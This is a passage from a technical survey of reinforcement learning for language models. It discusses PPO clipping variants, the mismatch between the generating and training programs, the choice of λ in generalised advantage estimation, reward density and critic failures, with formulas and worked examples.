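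A clipped token also has no gradient to bring it back. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this expression peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At 1.5 its slope is −1.5, which pulls the ratio back towards the limit, whereas the slope of PPO's clipped objective there is zero.

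Even a perfectly bounded ratio would not guarantee a small change in the policy, because PPO computes the ratio only for the sampled token. That token's probability could stay at 0.5 while another's falls from 0.3 to almost zero, and the ratio would remain exactly 1. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, although other theory does support the objective.

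Most of this evidence comes from games and simulated robots. Language-model runs use very small learning rates, and their ratios usually stay close to 1. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratios for more than a billion tokens from reused batches were sharply concentrated around 1. In language models, the problems come mainly from a minority of tokens.

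### Rare tokens and near-certain tokens

A fixed range of ratios allows very different changes in probability depending on where a token starts. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 1.188 |

Clipping can limit tiny changes to the policy while allowing much larger ones. If a good token starts with a probability of 0.001, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.0012. If it starts at 0.9, it can never reach its upper clipping limit, because no probability exceeds 1. A token whose probability is being reduced from 0.99 can lose almost 0.2 before clipping takes effect.

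*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) described a similar problem outside language models. Under ratio clipping, actions that were already unlikely tended to become even less likely, so the method widened the clipping limits for those actions. The problem is more serious with a large vocabulary, where most tokens have tiny probabilities at any point.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect by turning clipping off for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved at mathematics substantially faster. The tokens whose updates clipping had been blocking mostly had probabilities below 0.15, and often came at points where the policy spread its probability across several possible next tokens.

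### Asymmetric limits

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses PPO's clipped objective but, like GRPO, calculates advantages from groups of responses instead of using a critic. In early runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell quickly, and responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. The researchers attributed this to the upper clipping limit and raised it from 1.2 to 1.28, a change they call Clip-Higher.

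For a token with probability 0.001, this raises the limit only from 0.0012 to 0.00128. But each round's limit is based on the token's probability at the start of that round, so the difference compounds. After ten rounds at the limit, the probability would reach about 0.006 under the old rule and 0.012 under the new one. The token would also need to appear in the samples, which a token this rare seldom does.

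With the higher limit, entropy stayed high, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%. That is a small part of the recipe's total gain, from 30% to 50%. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the size of this gain may depend on the order.

They left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it could push some tokens' probabilities to zero. Qi and colleagues got a different result when they removed limits only for rare tokens. Removing both limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning, while removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and performance dropped.

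### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that token-level ratios are the wrong tool when the reward covers a whole response. Weighting by ratios corrects for a change of policy only on average over many samples, and training sees just one sample from each token's distribution. Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean:

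$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO then clips the whole response or none of it. Because averaging brings the ratio closer to 1, the limits are much tighter, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. In a response of 1,000 tokens, doubling the probability of one token while the rest stay the same gives a ratio of about 1.0007, which is enough to exclude the whole response from the update if its advantage is positive.

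In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet learned more from the same amount of computation. It was especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed, which made token ratios change sharply. GRPO needed routing replay, which records the original choice of experts and reuses it during training, but GSPO trained stably without it.

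GSPO's benefit may not be due to its whole-response weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed those weights but kept the clipping. On a model of the same type, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit came from excluding responses whose probability had changed too much.

Whole-response clipping also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it discards the whole response, including tokens whose probabilities changed little, and that large changes at a few positions can cancel out in the average. If only two tokens change, and one's probability doubles while the other's halves, the ratio is exactly 1. GSPO also gives every token in a response the same weight. A variant called GSPO-token allows a different advantage for each token, which a method with a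 critic would need.

Gao and colleagues, also on the Qwen team, tried a compromise in which each token's influence fades smoothly as its ratio moves away from 1. It fades faster for tokens with negative advantages, because lowering one token's probability raises the scores of many others, most of them irrelevant, and so these updates are more likely to cause instability. The method stayed stable for longer than GRPO and GSPO and reached higher accuracy, but it could also eventually become unstable.

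### Limiting the probability that moves

Several newer methods return to TRPO's idea of limiting the change in the whole distribution. *TROLL* (2025) replaces clipping with a differentiable projection that brings the new distribution back inside a trust region. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but converts the trust region into a range of allowed ratios that varies with the token's probability.

Qi and colleagues' simpler method, DPPO, blocks an update when the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favours and the distribution has changed by more than a set amount. Measuring the full change would take too much memory, so the basic version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.1, DPPO would allow a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which has a ratio of 100 but changes the probability by only 0.0099. It would block a fall from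 0.99 to 0.80, which changes the probability by 0.19 even though its ratio of about 0.81 is inside PPO's range. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well made little difference.

To find out which updates cause collapse, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% on such a set. Training without limits collapsed. The researchers prevented this by blocking only updates with a negative advantage where the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These never made up more than 0.5% of all updates. Blocking them only after a fall of more than 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

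DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with Clip-Higher in five larger mathematics experiments. It also reached higher rewards than GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model. Higher rewards do not necessarily mean better responses, but one of the resulting models also did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of instruction following.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

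Calculating the ratios described so far requires the probability each token had when the policy generated it. In practice, however, one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they group and round their calculations differently. Computer arithmetic has limited precision, so even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

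*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two sources of change. Let $q$ be the probability from the generating program and $p$ the training program's probability for the same token before any update. The full ratio is then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{p} \times \frac{p}{q}$$

Standard PPO clipping acts on the first factor, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The second factor is the numerical mismatch between the programs. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the first factor grows as updates accumulate, while the second stays roughly constant through training.

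Most mismatches are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found log-probability gaps of nearly 1.0 for some tokens, which is a ratio of about 2.7 before any update to the model. In one example, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

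To measure how much this mismatch harms training, the researchers built a generating program called VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used generating program, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both runs took one gradient step per batch, so no responses were stale. With vLLM, the training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended at 6.7%. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and accuracy ended at 53.4%. Taking a single step per batch therefore avoids stale responses but does not correct a mismatch between the generating and training programs.

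Reusing batches leaves a choice about which probability to put in the ratio's denominator. The same researchers tested both options with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

- Using the training program's recalculated probability, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. During the first fall, the usual measures of KL divergence from the old policy looked normal.
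- Using the generating program's own probability, reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.
- With VeXact the two probabilities are identical, and reward stayed around 0.93.

The second option fails because the gradients still come from the training program. An update can move a token's probability in the right direction in that program without doing so in the program that generates the responses. Early in training, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

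Qi and colleagues found that DPPO needs to measure change from the generating program's probability to stay stable. When they used the recalculated probability instead, a previously stable run collapsed. They estimate that skipping the recalculation also cuts the computation needed for training by about 25%. Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that GSPO could skip it too, since small errors matter less in an average over a whole response.

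Another approach, truncated importance sampling, corrects for the mismatch afterwards by multiplying each token's update by $p/q$ and capping the ratio when it is large. Qi and colleagues found that a related form of truncation made training less stable, possibly because it weakens the updates to rare tokens. In the VeXact experiments, however, capping $p/q$ and rejecting responses with large total mismatches came close to matching VeXact. The two groups used different objectives and thresholds, so we can't tell from these results whether truncation helps in general.

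Other fixes reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including using the same calculation routines in both programs, replaying the choice of experts, and switching from the BF16 number format to FP16, which rounds more finely. The reproducible routines that VeXact uses for exact matching are somewhat slower, and generation is already one of the slowest parts of a round.

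## From one score to a signal for every token

The advantage determines which way a token's probability moves and how strongly, while clipping limits how far it moves in one round. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates the advantage by combining the actual rewards in the batch, which are noisy, with the critic's predictions, which are steadier but may be wrong. A setting called λ controls the balance.

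### Adding up prediction errors

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built GAE from the mistakes a critic makes from one step to the next. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$. Once the policy has chosen the token, the critic makes a new prediction from the longer text. The one-step prediction error is

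$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with the prediction set to zero once the response has ended. This is the formula for the true advantage with the critic's predictions in place of the true values. If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ is the advantage.

If the critic is wrong about the text after the token, $\delta_t$ is wrong too. One remedy is to wait a few tokens and collect some real rewards before relying on a prediction. Adding up $k$ errors does this:

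$$\hat{A}^{(k)}_t = \delta_t + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The predictions in between cancel, because each error adds a prediction that the next error subtracts. If the sum runs to the end of the response, no later prediction remains, so the estimate is the total reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$.

GAE averages the estimates for every $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ each time:

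$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{A}^{(1)}_t + \lambda \hat{A}^{(2)}_t + \lambda^2 \hat{A}^{(3)}_t + \dots\big) = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The simpler form on the right comes from adding up the weights on each error. The error $\delta_t$ appears in every estimate, so its weight is $(1-\lambda)(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = 1$. The next error, $\delta_{t+1}$, appears in every estimate except the one-step estimate, so its weight is $\lambda$. In general, $\delta_{t+l}$ has weight $\lambda^l$. In practice, the program starts at the last token and works backwards with $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$, so one pass gives the advantage of every token.

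The program computes all the advantages before it updates the critic. Schulman and colleagues explain that, in the extreme case, a critic updated first could memorise the batch. It would then make no prediction errors, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

### What λ trades

Bias is error that remains no matter how many responses the program averages over. Variance is the scatter between batches, which averages out with enough data.

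At λ = 1, the advantage is the total reward minus $V(s_t)$. This baseline depends only on the text before the token, so the critic's mistakes add noise to the gradient but no bias. At λ = 0, the advantage also includes the critic's prediction after the token, so the critic's mistakes can depend on which token the policy chose. If the critic undervalues any partial response containing an unusual but correct word, each use of that word gets an undeserved penalty, and averaging over more responses does not remove it.

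Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than variance, because bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. Their original formula also includes a discount γ on later rewards. Setting γ below 1 causes bias even when the critic is perfect, while setting λ below 1 causes it only when the critic is inaccurate. RLHF normally sets γ to 1, so only λ is left to control the trade-off between bias and variance.

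In their experiments with simulated robots, λ = 0 gave estimates that were too biased to work well, and values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best. For a two-legged runner, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. But the runner received a reward every hundredth of a second, mainly for its forward speed, so many of an action's consequences affected the rewards soon afterwards.

Language-model trainers adopted a similar setting even though their main reward arrives only at the end of the response. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the common default of λ = 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games. In those tasks, rewards accumulate along the way and their total varies a lot, so reducing variance was a priority.

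### How a terminal reward fades

Leave the KL penalty aside for now, so that the only reward is the score $R$ at the last token, $T$. At λ = 1, the advantage of every token is $R - V(s_t)$. For other values of λ, collecting the terms in the GAE sum gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

The first two terms form a weighted average of the actual score and the critic's later predictions, with weights that add up to 1. The score's weight shrinks by a factor of λ for each token of distance from the end:

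| λ | 10 tokens before the end | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | Effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decay was a modest problem for early RLHF. At λ = 0.95, the score would keep about 9% of its weight at the first token of a 48-token summary, roughly the longest that Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote. In a 10,000-token reasoning trace, only the last 90 or so tokens would get more than 1% of that weight.

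The weight taken from the score goes to the critic's predictions. This does no harm if the critic is accurate, because it has already learned from earlier responses how such openings tend to turn out. But the outcome of the current response can no longer correct the critic's mistakes. An opening that the critic wrongly predicts will fail gets a negative advantage even when the response ends in a correct answer.

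Adding the KL penalty back makes the imbalance worse. The penalty applies at every token, so the deductions close to a given token keep most of their weight. At λ = 0.95, the opening tokens of a long response get a direct signal about staying close to the reference model and almost none about the response's quality.

The same decay can affect the critic's training. Fitting the critic to the total reward that followed each token avoids the problem, but many programs use $\hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ as the target, where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction before the update. When λ is below 1, the target for an early token in a long response consists almost entirely of the critic's own earlier predictions. The effect of the final score then spreads back from the end over many updates. In *RUDDER*, a study of delayed rewards, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved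 that with one-step targets, the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference in performance. The choice matters more when the only reward comes at the end. Yuan and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. This substantially improved PPO on long mathematics problems.

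Setting λ = 1 for the policy as well removes the decay but causes other problems. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2T-RLHF* that if the predicted values are small compared with the score, nearly all the advantages in a response have the same sign, so an update makes nearly all its tokens more likely or nearly all of them less likely. Under mild assumptions, the squared size of the gradient also grows at least in proportion to the length of the response, so long responses have more influence on training.

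### The same response with two critics

Suppose the policy answers a problem in four tokens and gets it right, so $R = 1$. Its true chance of success was 0.5 before each of the first two tokens and 0.9 before each of the last two, so the second token raised it from 0.5 to 0.9. The table compares an accurate critic with a flat one that predicts 0.5 before every token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
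|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate critic's prediction** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Flat critic's prediction** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

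With the accurate critic and λ = 0, the decisive token stands out. At λ = 1, the first token gets as much credit as the second, because the critic predicted 0.5 before both. With the flat critic, λ = 1 gives all four tokens the same credit, and λ = 0 gives all the credit to the last token, the only point where a prediction turned out wrong.

At λ = 1, the flat critic's advantages are right on average, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the expected gradient. After the first token, half of all completions succeed and half fail, so its advantage averages 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. After the second token, 90% succeed, so its advantage averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is its true advantage. The third token also averages 0.4, although its true advantage is zero. But the policy's choices at that position average 0.4 overall, and a shift shared by every choice cancels out of the expected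 gradient.

At λ = 0, the flat critic gives the first three tokens an advantage of zero whether the response succeeds or fails, so the policy could generate millions of responses without learning that the second token matters. A low λ therefore works best with an accurate critic, and can be much worse than a higher λ when the critic is inaccurate.

Real responses often resemble this example. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model's chance of success at intermediate points in its answers to competition mathematics problems. In one answer, a single step supplied the key insight, and from then on the model always reached the correct solution. Across a larger set of answers, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. The study measured whole reasoning steps, which can contain many tokens, so some tokens may be routine even within a decisive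 step.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. *VAPO*, a PPO recipe for training reasoning models, sets it separately for each response of length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight of the final score at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for a response of any length. *VAPO* (2025) uses α = 0.05. Its full recipe scored 60 on a mathematics test, compared with 45 without this adjustment.

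The formula extends the score's reach near the end of the response. With α = 0.05, λ is 0.998 for a response of 10,000 tokens, and the score keeps at least 37% of its weight over the last 500 tokens. With λ = 0.95, it keeps that much over only about the last 20. Earlier tokens still depend on the critic. The score's weight at the first token is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the improvement did not come from delivering the score directly to the opening tokens.

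Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, use α = 0.4, which leaves the score about 8% of its weight at the first token. They tested it on the small set of solvable mathematics problems from the DPPO experiments. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on separate competition problems peaked and then declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline but training was slower. The length-adjusted setting trained faster than λ = 1, and its accuracy declined less than with λ = 0.99. These runs used an improved critic; with the standard one, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 had made a stable run unstable.

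Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, kept even more of the score. They chose λ = 0.999888 so that the score would keep about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On a mixture of automatically generated reasoning tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model earned clearly higher rewards with this setting than with λ = 1. The result held for an ordinary critic and for one that could read the correct answer, though the evidence is two runs of each kind.

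Venkatraman and colleagues also point out that earlier studies mostly compared λ = 1 with much smaller values. The report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, compares only 0.95 and 1. At these lengths, credit assignment with λ = 0.95 depends almost entirely on the critic, so the failure of that setting does not show that λ = 1 is best. The three recipes differ in their models, tasks and critics, and the share of the score that reaches the first token ranges from almost none to 40%. The best setting probably depends on how reliable the critic is.

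### Why reward density matters

A dense reward gives the algorithm more information about where a response gained or lost points. To see how much this can help in a simple model, suppose a response has 200 tokens and its score is the sum of one contribution from each token. The contributions are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and each depends only on its own token.

The noisier the weights on the tokens in the policy gradient, the more responses training needs. Without a critic, the variance of a token's weight depends on how the rewards arrive and which of them the token receives:

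| What the token's weight includes | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|
| The total score, paid at the end | 200σ² |
| Its own contribution and all later ones, paid as they occur | About 100σ² on average |
| Its own contribution only | σ² |

The second row is an average because the first token's weight still includes all 200 contributions, while the last token's includes only one. Giving the rewards as they occur removes the noise from earlier tokens, which the current token cannot have affected, but leaves the noise from later ones, so dense rewards alone only halve the variance here. Most of the reduction comes from crediting each token with only its own contribution.

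To see the effect of a variance of 200σ², suppose each token adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. When a token adds a point, the response's total is positive 50% of the time, negative 44% and zero 6%. With a single score at the end and no critic, training therefore lowers this helpful token's probability 44% of the time. Its probability still rises on average, but only by a small margin. If the token were credited with its own contribution, it would get +1 every time. Using the total score instead takes roughly 200 times as many responses to estimate the gradient equally well.

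### What a perfect critic would recover

The comparison changes if the terminal reward comes with a perfect critic. Future contributions average zero, so the true value before token $t$ is the sum of the earlier contributions. At λ = 1, the advantage is the score minus that sum, which leaves the token's own contribution and all later ones. The variance of this advantage averages about 100σ², the same as with dense rewards added up from each token onwards.

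At λ = 0, the advantage is the difference between two neighbouring values, which equals the token's own contribution and has variance σ². For λ between 0 and 1, the variance far from the end is $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$, or about 10σ² at λ = 0.95. A perfect critic would therefore recover the whole dense signal from a single score at the end. A dense reward is useful to the extent that the actual critic fails to do this.

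The same equivalence holds beyond sums of independent contributions. Schulman and colleagues show that replacing the rewards with a perfect critic's one-step errors, a form of reward shaping, turns an action's delayed effect into an immediate one. The later errors average to zero and add only noise, which a lower λ reduces.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the rewards. They spread a delayed reward over the steps that led to it, and call the redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step. Each step's reward must then be the difference between consecutive Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected total reward after a particular action. In text, the Q-value of a token is the value of the text up to and including that token. The redistributed rewards therefore match a perfect critic's one-step errors, apart from an extra amount at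 the first token that depends only on the prompt. To find these rewards, a model must learn to predict the outcome from the steps, which is much like the critic's task.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) examines whether learning from final outcomes is inherently harder than learning from feedback on every step. It proves that a dataset with only total rewards can yield rewards for each step, with some extra error that depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions that matter. The paper also proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal reward for each step, while Q-values can lead to a worse policy. In principle, then, final scores contain enough information, but it is difficult to extract from a limited number of responses.

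One measure of how close a critic comes is explained variance, the share of the variation in scores that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

At λ = 1, the advantage is $R - V$, so this score directly measures how much variance the critic removes, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. A score of zero means the critic does no better than a constant. In the 200-token example, even a perfect critic would score only about 0.5 over the whole response, because at a typical point half of the variation comes from tokens the policy has not yet written.

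Explained variance does not measure whether the critic can distinguish neighbouring tokens, an ability that matters more as λ falls. Suppose each of the critic's predictions in the 200-token example has an independent error with a variance of 10σ². At λ = 1, this raises the average variance of the advantages only from about 100σ² to 110σ². At λ = 0, it raises it from σ² to 21σ², so nearly all of the variance is critic error. The total is still much lower than at λ = 1, but the critic repeats its error whenever the same text comes up, so averaging over more responses does not remove it, as it would if the errors were fresh each time.

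### Where text differs from the example

Words do not contribute to the score independently. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and whether that helps depends on the surrounding text. Early tokens also affect how much later tokens can contribute. Choosing a good method for a proof may earn nothing at that point but make every later step more likely to succeed. Crediting a token only with its immediate contribution loses nothing in the 200-token example, because later contributions don't depend on earlier tokens, but in real text it would ignore much of an early token's effect. A token's credit has to include its effect on the rest of the response, and estimating that effect again requires a value.

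Tokens also differ in how much they contribute to the outcome. If most steps barely change the chance of success, as in the answers that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined, a terminal reward without a critic gives a noisy signal to many tokens that deserve little or no credit. Accurate token-level credit would avoid this noise.

Real answers also differ from the example in ways that make a single score more useful. A capable answer is often good throughout, so the contributions of its tokens tend to rise and fall together. If all 200 contributions were equal, the total would have the right sign for every token, and splitting it up would gain little.

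The example also assumes that each token makes a definite contribution. A reward model gives one imperfect score to a whole response, and that total can be divided among the tokens in many ways. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge claims, refusals and tone, not isolated tokens, and that dividing the score too finely can amplify the reward model's mistakes. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model at high learning rates, dividing the score by token caused early instability more often than dividing it by sentence. The token-level shares came from a small network trained alongside the policy, with no token-level labels to check them against, so the instability is evidence against unreliable dense rewards more than against dense rewards in general.

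## How the critic fails when reward comes only at the end

When the reward comes only at the last token, the critic has one score per response to learn from, even if the chance of success changed sharply along the way. Researchers check the critic's predictions against Monte Carlo value estimates. They take a partial response, have the policy complete it many times, and average the rewards. With 256 completions and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

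### A critic that undervalues early tokens

When Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long mathematics problems with PPO's usual settings, its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The preference for short responses came from the advantages, which were biased further upwards the earlier a token came in a response. The reward itself did not favour short responses, because the rule-based checker scored only the final answer.

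The researchers traced the bias to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, which tends to give less complete text lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response goes on. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, and GAE adds up the errors that follow a token, so it overestimates the advantages of early tokens the most.

A simplified example shows why this shortens responses. Suppose that, partway through its reasoning, the policy has a 50% chance of being right whether it answers now or keeps thinking. Neither choice is better, so both have a true advantage of zero. The copied critic predicts a value of only 0.1, and its prediction rises by 0.001 with each further token. If the policy answers now, it receives the real reward and the advantage averages 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it keeps thinking, then at λ = 0.95 the advantage includes only about 20 tokens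 of the rise, or 0.02. Training therefore pushes the policy to stop thinking and answer. At λ = 1, both advantages would include the full reward and average 0.4.

The proposed fix, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), starts by training the critic alone. A frozen policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, which the researchers interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. This slower stage improved the policy's later accuracy. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The drop at 150 steps may have occurred because the critic had begun to overfit.

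VC-PPO also includes the separate λ settings described earlier, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy. The results depend on the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once:

| Method | Context length | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8k | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 8k | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 8k | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 8k | 35.8 |
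| VC-PPO | 16k | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 16k | 38.9 |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement "from 5.6 to 49.0", but this compares PPO at a context length of 8k with VC-PPO at 16k. When both use 8k, the score rises from 5.6%, a failed run, to 41.9%, which still beats GRPO.

The contribution of the separate λ settings is less clear. In another experiment, the researchers kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the policy's. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The run without separate settings also scored 29.4%, and the two runs matched on a second benchmark, so it probably used λ = 1 for both models. If so, the experiments show that a well-prepared critic lets the policy benefit from a λ below 1, but not how much of PPO's original failure came from using 0.95 for the critic's targets.

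### A critic that cannot rank the next steps

Pretraining gives the critic a reasonable starting point, but the critic must also distinguish good steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution, estimated the value of each with 256 completions, and checked whether the critic gave the best step its highest prediction. Random guessing would pick the best step 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training.

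The critic's failure did not show in its explained variance, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Values that high normally indicate a well-trained critic, but a critic can reach them just by telling easy problems from hard ones. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect this is because early steps resemble text the critic has already seen, while later steps are more varied.

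VinePPO replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates. At each boundary between steps, the policy completes the solution nine times, and the average reward of those completions is the estimated value at that point. The change in value over a step becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The policy does not train on the extra completions.

These estimates are unbiased but noisy. At a true value of 0.5, nine completions give a standard error of about 0.17, and each advantage compares two such estimates. Even so, VinePPO picked the best of the five steps with high accuracy. Increasing the number of completions from one to three to nine improved the policy's accuracy each time. It also sped up training overall, because each update was more effective.

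The researchers trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations, and the gap was wider on MATH. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
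|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The step times fit the saving for the larger model. For the smaller model, they imply a saving of about 1.9 times, so the 3.0 figure may be too high.

At a sampling temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, PPO's training diverged, while VinePPO learned faster than at lower temperatures. Higher temperatures produce more varied responses, so a critic has to estimate the value of more unfamiliar text. VinePPO's Monte Carlo estimates do not depend on earlier training on similar text.

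The comparison does not isolate the effect of more accurate values, because the two methods also calculate advantages differently. PPO used λ = 1, the best setting in the researchers' search, so each token's advantage included the randomness of everything written after it. VinePPO's advantage covers only one step, much like setting λ = 0 with steps in place of tokens. Accurate values make a one-step advantage safe, but some of the gain comes from removing the later randomness.

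### Flat predictions for changing values

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied how the critic's predictions change within a response. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with PPO, then estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 completions from each point. The true values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The researchers call this value flattening and found it in both correct and incorrect responses, at several stages of training.

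The researchers found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. Flattening therefore also occurs outside language tasks. But a larger grid gives the critic more squares to learn with the same training, so the test can't distinguish flattening from undertraining.

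Part of the explanation lies in the critic's loss. At λ = 1 with only a terminal reward, every token in a response has the same target, $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ the average of its predictions over the response. Each error can be written as

$$v_t - R = (v_t - \bar{v}) + (\bar{v} - R)$$

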